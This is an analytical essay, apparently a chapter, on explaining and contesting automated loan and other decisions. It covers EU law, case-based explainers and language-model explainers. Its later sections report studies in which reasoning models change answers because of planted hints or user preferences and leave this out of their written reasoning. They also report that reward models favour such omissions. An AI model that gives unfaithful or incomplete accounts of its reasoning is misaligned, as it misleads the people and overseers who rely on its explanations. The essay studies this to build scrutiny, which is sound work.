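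Reingold and colleagues tested a second opinion that came with reasons. Their 178 participants judged 20 hotel reviews, and the main model was wrong about eight. Some participants saw only its prediction and explanation, while others also saw a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. The second group followed the main model's mistakes less often, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If accuracy stayed the same, the second group must also have rejected more of the 12 correct predictions. In this study the two models disagreed about every review, so the disagreement could make people more cautious in general but could not show them which predictions to doubt.

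Another group in that experiment saw the evidence for and against the prediction in a single explanation from the main model. They followed the model's mistakes more often than people who saw a second model disagree. The argument game in AF-CBA also puts the objections inside an explanation, which ends with the model's side winning, so readers may take them less seriously than they would a separate warning.

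Agreement can also do harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of second-hand cars with advice from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see the AI's result for each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. People who saw the sources agree followed the advice more often, even though it was no more likely to be right. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions.

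Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, report a similar effect with panels of AI advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. The 348 participants predicted people's income, reoffending and dating choices. They made better decisions with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. People relied too much on advisers who nearly all agreed, though a single dissenter reduced the pressure to follow them. Wide disagreement confused people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams also switched to the AI's answer more readily when their AI advisers agreed, and more often failed to use correct advice when the advisers disagreed.

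None of these experiments on second opinions and panels used precedents that a person could inspect, and a loan officer who can read A's file may do better than someone who sees only a conflicting label. The experiments still give a lender good reason not to report every agreement. On the full Churn data, precedent supported 97 per cent of correct predictions and 94 per cent of wrong ones, so a note that past cases support the decision would make it more persuasive but add almost no information. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. For the admissions model with an error rate of 5 per cent, the warning would say that precedent does not support this prediction, but that about three in four predictions like it are still correct.

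## Can disagreement justify challenging a decision?

A warning that is wrong about three times in four cannot show that applicant C should have received her loan, but it may be a good enough reason to review her file. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which warrants a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is strong enough to reverse the decision. The paper's account of contestability uses the triggering standard. People can contest a decision if they have information that gives them grounds to demand that the decision maker revoke it, or at least review, correct or rerun it.

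Contesting a decision is different from recourse, which means getting a better result next time. If the lender tells C that an income of 50,000 would have brought approval, she can look for a better-paid job, but this advice assumes the refusal was sound. To contest the refusal, she needs evidence about that past decision, and the kind of evidence depends on what she thinks went wrong.

### Grounds for a challenge

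C's simplest complaint would be that the lender used wrong data. Suppose she owes 8,000 but a clerk typed 80,000. For an explainer that uses the same record, A's approval would no longer cover her, because A owed only 10,000. The explainer could cite B's refusal and give a reasonable-sounding argument, based on the typing error, that C's large debt outweighs her higher income and longer employment.

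An explanation that follows the model may not reveal the error either. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake if it gave a required ratio that she already met, but the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote propose showing her the record and asking whether it is right, which requires no explainer.

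The dispute may also be about how to classify the facts. Suppose C has worked freelance for six years, but the lender counts only salaried jobs. AF-CBA takes each value as given, so it could not explain why her record shows zero. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Explaining Factor Ascription*, find the same gap in explainers for legal cases. Their example is *Arco v. Chemcast*, a trade secrets dispute about a grommet, a ring that lines a hole. The factors in the case all favoured the defendant; for instance, competitors already knew the information. But Arco had argued that a patent covered its design, and the court rejected this because the defendant's grommet lacked a recess that the patent described. An explanation that only weighed the factors would not have addressed Arco's argument.

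If C suspects that the lender refused her because of her ethnicity, she needs to know what the model did. The precedents cannot show this, because the case base records only income, debt and employment. A's approval rules out one innocent explanation, that C was weaker on those features than anyone the lender accepts, but it leaves many others. The most direct evidence would be a counterfactual in which changing only her ethnicity turns the refusal into an approval. Huang and Grote argue that this should be enough for her to contest the decision, even if ethnicity was not the main reason and a smaller change to other features would also have reversed it.

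Some complaints of this kind also need an independent argument. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers' software rejected him after a personality test. To blame the test, he had to show that a better score would have got him an interview, which is a claim about the software. He also had to show that his illness had caused the low score and had little bearing on the work. No explanation of the software could establish that, but reports from his previous jobs could help.

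Testing for forbidden factors also takes many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. So a tester has to try combinations of changes. Three protected characteristics with two values each give seven combinations to try, and ten give 1,023.

C's best complaint is that the lender treated her worse than A, a similar applicant who was weaker on every feature but got a loan. C can make this argument without knowing anything about the model, and a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would not include it. But precedent has less force against a lender than in court. In many legal systems, judges have to follow earlier decisions or explain why they do not apply. A lender may have raised its standards since it approved A, or may know something about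 C that the three features leave out. A's approval gives C a good reason to ask what was different about her, but it does not entitle her to the loan.

Finally, C might say that the model is unreliable. In general, that depends on its track record, which she has no way to measure. Huang and Grote assign this job to experts, and hold that developers and decision makers have to show that the model works. (They use "justification" for this question of whether anyone should use the model at all.)

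Even a reliable model can be wrong about one person. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The pattern is sensible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has a good argument that his case is among the 5 per cent it gets wrong. To make that argument, he needs an explanation that follows the model, so that he knows his diet affected the prediction, and independent medical knowledge to show why it should not have.

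C could combine the two in the same way. If the model refused her because of an odd dip in its scores for incomes around 45,000, only an explanation that follows the model would reveal the dip. A's approval at 40,000 would help show that the dip does not reflect how the lender itself judges applicants.

### Reaching a decision and defending it

People who value a justification more than an account of the model's workings usually compare the model to a judge. Legal theorists distinguish discovery, the process by which a judge reaches a conclusion, from justification, the reasons the judge gives for it. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, describe a justification as an argument meant to show that the decision is right, given a convincing account of the facts and the law. They doubt that a description of discovery could replace it. Much of a judge's thinking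 is unconscious, so nobody can describe it, and the rest includes wrong turns that have no bearing on whether the decision is right.

According to Mumford and colleagues, a legal explanation must be able to persuade the losing party and survive an appeal, but it doesn't have to describe how the judge reached the decision. They mention a popular caricature in which the law is whatever the judge had for breakfast. Even if breakfast caused a ruling, the written opinion would still have to show that the law supports the ruling.

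Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies this distinction to credit scoring. His argument runs as follows:

1. Technical explainers grew out of the needs of developers, who use them to find bugs and improve models.
2. Consumers need something else, which is knowledge they can use to understand a decision, protect their interests and contest it.
3. A list of feature weights does not provide this, and neither does a bare statement that the lender used AI. In research that Górski cites, lawyers who saw the output of technical explainers were unsure what to make of it. Weights for the model as a whole can also mislead an individual, because income may matter most on average while credit history decided this case.
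4. The right to an explanation should therefore include a legal justification. Technical explanations alone let a lender comply on paper without helping the consumer, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

The justification he has in mind sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connects them in an argument. He writes that nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired, yet technical explainers often offer something similar. He also compares a credit score to expert testimony. A Polish court is not bound by an expert's opinion. It rarely departs from one, but it cannot justify a judgment merely by stating that an expert has decided the matter. A bank that buys a score from an agency should likewise give its own reasons.

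For C, that would mean learning which of her circumstances made the loan too risky, and under which of the lender's rules. This would help her more than being told that income had a weight of 0.9. But Górski's evidence mostly concerns the failings of technical explanations, and he reports no test of whether consumers who receive a legal justification are better at contesting wrong decisions.

Górski's own list of what the lender should disclose, which comes from official European guidelines, also goes beyond justification. It includes how the lender built the profile it used and how it used that profile to decide about this person, neither of which an argument from past cases contains. Górski would let the lender keep the model's exact workings secret but would still require it to describe the real procedure.

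### Good reasons for a bad process

The comparison with judges also supports the other side. Rotolo and Sartor note that a causal explanation of a legal decision can reveal that the judge was prejudiced, took a bribe or wanted to help a friend. A well-argued opinion would not excuse the bribe, and it might make people less likely to suspect one. Similarly, the law students trusted a racially biased bail model when its explanation left out race.

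Górski mentions two cases that show how reasons can both help and harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits cases, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and officials relied on the results because the "computer said so". A duty to give reasons might have made officials notice that they had none. But if software had composed a plausible reason for each family, the discrimination could have been harder to detect. In the American *Loomis* case, courts accepted that COMPAS's workings could stay secret if the decision had a separate rationale. Such a rationale does not help a defendant who suspects that the secret score was biased and influenced the judge.

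Rotolo and Sartor point out that having to write a convincing justification can lead judges to reject or change an outcome they cannot defend. A model's justification usually lacks this advantage. In C's case, the explainer runs after the model has refused her, and its argument cannot change the output. AF-CBA can also find a winning argument for almost any output as long as it has a case to cite, if necessary by using an empty compensation, so even a judge who relied on it would rarely have to reconsider an outcome.

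The comparison therefore works only if someone can change the decision when the argument for it turns out to be weak. Suppose a loan officer sees that the only way to defend refusing C a loan is to imagine that the lender has already refused someone exactly like C. If the officer can approve the loan, she is like a judge who has tried and failed to write an opinion. If she has to send the refusal anyway, the justification doesn't affect the decision and may only make C less likely to challenge it.

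### What European law requires

European law gives C several rights to information, mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act. These rights differ in how much they depend on how the model actually works.

| Provision | What it gives the person | Would an independent explainer be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, its significance and its consequences | No, because the information must describe the procedure actually used |
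| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and the right to contest the decision | No, but it could supply arguments for the challenge |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A clear explanation of the credit assessment, including its logic, risks and effect on the decision | No, because it does not describe the assessment's logic |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, though it could help to explain a human's part in the decision |

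Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, it requires at least the three safeguards in the table. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score from an outside agency can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, as Górski notes.

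In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what people can demand under Article 15. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case took this as a clear sign that the information did not match the facts.

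In CK's case, the explanation pointed to the opposite outcome from the decision, and this mismatch made the court suspicious. The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had obtained the one that led to the refusal. An argument that cites A and B could be honest and useful to C, but it would not meet this duty, because the model may never have used the argument's reasons.

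However, the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is acceptable, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Huang and Grote's analysis shows why one example may not be enough. A lender could truthfully tell C that a higher income would have brought approval without mentioning that a different address would have done so too. Because the CJEU based the right to an explanation mainly on the need to contest decisions, a national court should ask for more than the one counterfactual that the lender prefers.

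Under the judgment, C can also ask for her record without asking for an explanation, because the right to check that personal data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15. If the lender objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much C may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in order to protect trade secrets was incompatible with this case-by-case approach.

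The AI Act adds a right for some decisions that people make with the help of AI. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated.

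Suppose a loan officer sees the model's score, reads an argument from precedent and refuses an applicant because of that argument. The precedent is then one of the main elements of the decision, and the officer can honestly cite it. If the officer never considered the precedent, citing it afterwards would misrepresent the decision. In both cases the lender must also explain the model's role, which the precedent does not show.

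Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring at all, because its third paragraph excludes cases where other EU law already provides the right, and he thinks the Consumer Credit Directive does so. But under that paragraph, Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that other law does not provide the right, so a court could still use it to fill any gaps in the directive.

It is also unclear when people can use the right in Article 86. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept that date but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with most duties for those systems, to 2 December 2027. It does not explain how the right, which covers only high-risk systems, works before the classification rules apply. The right may exist now, because Annex III already lists the systems,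 or it may be unusable until December 2027.

If a lender starts using a high-risk system before the new date, the amended Act applies to that system only if its design later changes significantly. On its face, this exemption could also cover Article 86. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

### Who should have to explain a disagreement?

The lender could use a case-based explainer before it makes a decision, when mistakes are easiest to correct. In the earlier admissions example, doing so would catch about a third of the mistakes. But once an applicant complains, the lender has an interest in defending itself. Forced outcomes depend on the case base, so the lender could leave out A's file, and the disagreement over C would disappear. Huang and Grote worry that decision makers could select counterfactuals in the same way.

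Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could have asked about the personality test and then about his race, instead of being told that a PhD would have got him the job, which was true but useless to him. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information. People may also not know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not know which habits matter to a doctor. They therefore suggest adding case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier complaints. They present this as one possible arrangement, which they have not tested, and acknowledge that it would cost more.

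Giving C the case-based explainer would be harder, because to use A's approval she needs to know about A, who has a right to privacy. Three figures without a name may be safe to share, but a longer record could identify A. A regulator or court could see both A's full file and the model, and could use both kinds of explainer. The main disadvantage of relying on a regulator or court is delay. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK the information it owed her. The CJEU answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025, and the case then had to return there. Few people would wait that long over a phone contract, so the lender needs a quicker review of its own, with the regulator or court available if that fails.

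Huang and Grote observe that the person who contests a decision has to find the error, while developers and decision makers have to show that the model is reliable in general. This is a heavy burden for C because the lender has nearly all the evidence. Dividing it would be fairer. C would only have to show that the lender approved a weaker applicant, and the lender would then have to explain the difference, for example by pointing to a bankruptcy in her file, a change in its lending policy, or what the model actually relied on. If the lender had no such reason, someone with the power to approve the loan should decide her application again without the model's output.

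The lender's reason should come from records that existed before C complained, such as a dated policy. Otherwise the lender could use the explainer to search for an excuse. But the lender shouldn't have to prove that the refusal was correct, because many outputs are correct even though precedent doesn't support them.

The burden should also depend on which outcomes the precedents support. If the case base contained G, the lender could cite that refusal in response to C, but would have to explain why it followed G's case and not A's. If the model had refused D, and the case base held only A and B, the precedents would not have required either outcome. D could not complain that the lender had approved a weaker applicant. The lender would still have to explain why D's higher income did not make up for the extra debt and shorter employment, and D could dispute that judgment.

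Agreement between the precedents and the model should not prevent a challenge. The applicant whom the model refused because of her neighbourhood was weaker than B on every feature, so precedent supported the refusal. That answers a complaint that she was treated unequally on those features, but not a complaint about the neighbourhood. To investigate the second complaint, she or a reviewer would have to change only the neighbourhood and run the model again.

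## Does the answer change when a language model writes the explanation?

LIME and AF-CBA build their explanations by fixed procedures, so a reader can find out what each explanation is based on. A language model, a neural network trained to produce text, follows no such procedure. If a lender asked one to explain why C was refused, it could write a fluent paragraph about her job history without citing a past case or testing the model that refused her.

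Developers can use a language model as an explainer in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the explainer works from | How far it accommodates the model |
|---|---|---|
| A language model explains its own answer | The same network that produced the answer | Readers usually take the text as an account of the model's reasoning, but ordinary training does not make it one |
| A second language model explains the answer from outside | The input, the output and sometimes the first model's written reasoning | Very little, unless someone tests its claims on the first model |
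| Researchers train an explainer on the first model's internal activity | Measurements of that activity and of what happens when it changes | The most, because training rewards explanations that match the measurements |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes self-explaining language models as a modern continuation of MYCIN's explanation facility. But MYCIN translated the rules it had just run, whereas a language model generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, and that explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

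### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train some of them, called reasoning models, to do this at length by rewarding correct answers. To test whether the written reasoning is faithful, researchers plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Their test has two steps:

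1. The model answers each question twice, once as written and once with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The researchers keep only the questions on which the hint makes the model switch to B.
2. Another language model judges whether the reasoning attributes the switch to the professor. Merely repeating the hint doesn't count.

In one example, a model correctly answers that the Mississippian culture built temple mounds, but switches to the Hohokam when a professor prefers that answer. Faithful reasoning would state that the Mississippians seemed the better fit but the model deferred to the professor. Unfaithful reasoning states only that the Hohokam built temple mounds.

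| Hint | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 2% |
| A black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 25% | 3% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The percentages show how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but lacks its reasoning training, acknowledged the professor hint only 7 per cent of the time.

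This is the same kind of test as changing only a defendant's race in the bail model. It can show that an explanation left out something that mattered, but reasoning that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else. In a few of the apparent omissions, the hint may not have affected the answer, because models switched answers by chance about 1 to 5 per cent of the time. The reasoning models switched roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the time when they saw a hint.

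Chua and Evans suspect that older training methods discouraged models from acknowledging hints. Developers often used a reward model to score the whole response, including the reasoning, by how much people would like it. The researchers had no access to those reward models, so they used GPT-4o to score pairs of responses, and it strongly preferred the ones that did not acknowledge the hint. This indirect evidence suggests that training an explainer to satisfy its readers could make it less honest.

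### What newer tests found

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of these cases according to one judge, and in 82.6 per cent according to a method that combined keywords with three other judges. By the first measure, the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Models acknowledged hints about stolen answer keys more often (79.4 per cent) than hints claiming that they had given the same answer before (35.5 per cent).

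For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent across all hints that a judge could assess from text. Chen, Benton and colleagues had found 39 per cent in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These figures are therefore not good evidence of steady progress since 2025, because they depend on the test as much as on the model.

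Someone like C would normally see only a model's final answer, but Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in only 28.6 per cent of final answers, compared with about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0 and 93 per cent. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, so some may simply have kept their answers short. Either way, a lender that passed on only the final answer would leave out the most useful part of the output.

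Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, set a stricter standard. They gave 15 models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked for advice on matters like a county vote on resettling refugees. To meet the standard, the reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference in passing.

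The preference was either in the user's message or in material, such as emails, that a software tool had returned. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it from raw material instead of reading a summary. The share of all answers that followed a preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tools.

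Instructing the models to say where their information came from narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at reporting preferences in the user's message. A loan officer who tells a model to "list everything that influenced you" therefore cannot rely on the list being complete.

An outside reader may also gain little from the reasoning. Gema and colleagues asked another language model to detect tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Adding the reasoning to the conversation and answer improved its score by at most 0.02. A weaker detector gained slightly more from the reasoning.

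Access to a model's internal activity helps to detect unfaithful reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated the activity in successive layers of a model into the words that activity made likely. They compared these patterns in faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same questions, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish them. On reasoning by the model Qwen3, the classifier scored about 0.75 on average across five datasets, compared with about 0.58 for a language model that read only the text. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and an applicant or outside auditor would rarely have the access it needs.

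### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

If a model has useful information about itself that outsiders lack, it should be its own best explainer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this idea by training explainers to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What sort of text activates a given pattern in the target's internal activity?
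- How would the output change if part of that activity came from a different input?
- How would the answer change without the hint in the question?

The researchers found the correct answers with other methods and used those answers as training examples. The explainer received the internal activity as an input for the first two questions, but only the text for the third. The target model never changed, so the "self-explainer" was a copy trained to explain the original.

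The table shows how often each explainer's answers to the second and third questions were exactly right.

| Target | Question | Trained copy of the target | Trained different model | Untrained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hint removed | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hint removed | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Activity replaced | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activity replaced | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |

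In each row, the different model is the other target. The copy always did better, but training made a much larger difference than whether the explainer was a copy of the target. Without training, Qwen3 predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6 per cent of the time, although the answer changed on about two thirds of the test questions.

The copy's advantage doesn't prove that it can observe its own reasoning. It started as the same network, so it may predict the target's answer without the hint partly because it would give that answer itself.

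Results on the first question also suggest that an explainer's similarity to the target model matters more than whether it is a copy of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 for describing the original's internal patterns, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, but 74.1 when the researchers first aligned its internal activity with the target's. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, a version with extra training in following instructions explained it better than its own copy did, by 57 to 43.

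Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen explain each other and found no consistent advantage for self-explanation. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

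*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that the positive results arise because a model already works with its own internal representations, whereas an outsider has to learn to translate them. The model's advantage may therefore be real without involving anything like human introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related finding, that models predict themselves no better than expected given that every model is most similar to itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged self-access mixed.

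Self-explanation may have another advantage when a model changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that training a model to explain itself can shift its behaviour, and that the model's explanations then fit the new behaviour better than the fixed explanations it was trained on do. An outside explainer trained on the old behaviour could go out of date, like the canned text that Swartout criticised.

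These results support using an explainer that is closely related to the model and trained on measurements of it when the goal is to learn what the model did. That closeness is a drawback when the goal is to learn whether the model was right, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that even explanations of what a model did must be checked with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

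### Asking for reasons can change the decision

Unlike AF-CBA, a language model that classifies and explains in one response may give a different answer because it has to explain. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four models a few labelled examples and asked them to classify images. They asked for either the label alone or the label with one of four kinds of explanation, ranging from a plain sentence to statements in formal logic.

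Average accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent with no explanation to 90.1 per cent with formal logic, but hardly changed with a plain-language explanation. Most of the drop came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1 to 83.0 per cent, while the other three lost less than one point on average. On images of textures, another model did better with formal logic than without it. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that explaining is harder than predicting alone.

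The experiment also shows why a correct label does not guarantee that its explanation is correct. A model could name a flower correctly while giving the wrong number of petals. Anyone with the picture can count the petals, but a false statement about how the model used them would be much harder to detect.

### Using reasons to settle a disagreement

If two models disagree, a third could be used to choose between them based on their written reasons. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models that process both images and text. Two models compared a pair of photographs, scored the similarity of the faces from 0 to 1, and wrote a justification. A third model then gave a final score. The researchers tried 12 combinations of models on 200,000 pairs, half of which showed the same person twice.

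The best single model had an error rate of 1.30 per cent at the threshold where a system accepts different people as often as it rejects the same person.

| What the third model received | Lowest error rate among the 12 combinations |
|---|---|
| Scores | 1.17% |
| Scores and reasons | 1.22% |
| Scores and photographs | 1.08% |
| Scores, photographs and reasons | 1.06% |

Reasons made almost no difference to the best results. They lowered the error rate in all six combinations where one of the two weaker models, Intern or Ovis, made the final decision with access to the photographs. In five of those combinations, however, the error rate was still no lower than with scores alone.

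The reasons did affect how the third model handled disagreements. When it saw only scores, it usually stayed close to their average. When it also saw reasons and the scores were far apart, such as 0.95 and 0, it tended to side with the lower one. Estrada-Real and colleagues call this conservative, but point out that the lower score may be the wrong one. In face recognition, siding with a wrong low score could lock people out of their own accounts.

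Some explanations for wrong answers described the photographs well. One model gave two different people a score of 0.92, citing their nearly identical eyes, noses and mouths. The researchers judged this explanation specific and grounded in the photographs. The faces were alike, but that did not establish that they belonged to the same person.

The most useful reasons were those the third model could check. In one case, two models gave low scores because they had compared the wrong men in a crowded photograph. Their reasons showed which faces they had used, and the third model looked at the photographs and identified the mistake, but it still lowered its final score to reflect their opinions. The third model could also make mistakes of its own when it had the photographs. In another case, it compared two people within the same photograph and wrongly overrode both scores.

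### When the explainer can defend either answer

A language model could defend refusing C by writing that her income might not last, or defend approving her by pointing to her low debt. The rationalisation objection to AF-CBA is stronger here. AF-CBA's argument for the refusal at least contains an assumption that a careful reader would reject. A language model can avoid such assumptions by choosing a different argument, so the fact that it can defend a decision is almost no evidence for that decision.

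The order of the questions therefore matters. The language model's agreement means little if the lender reveals the refusal and then asks for reasons. If the model instead assesses C's application before learning the outcome, a disagreement is at least a second opinion. How much weight that opinion deserves depends on how often the language model is right and whether it shares the first model's mistakes, not on how eloquent its reasons are.

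An independent case base would let the lender check the language model's explanation, however well written it was. The lender could require the model to support a refusal by naming a past applicant who was refused and whose case for refusal was no stronger than C's. A simple program could then look up the record and compare its features with C's. With only A and B in the case base, no record would support refusing C, but A would support approval. An invented applicant would fail the check because the program would find no record. The program should also list every precedent for the opposite outcome, since a language model could cite a genuine case and leave out a better one.

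Past cases cannot test a claim about the model itself, such as the claim that C's neighbourhood played no part in the refusal. To test that, someone still has to change the neighbourhood and run the model again. The loan officer should treat claims such as "her income might not last" as speculation unless there is evidence for them in her file.

None of the experiments described here gave a language model a case base of this kind, so it is unclear how much these checks would improve people's decisions. The checks would at least give a loan officer a way to judge the explanation other than by how convincing it sounds.
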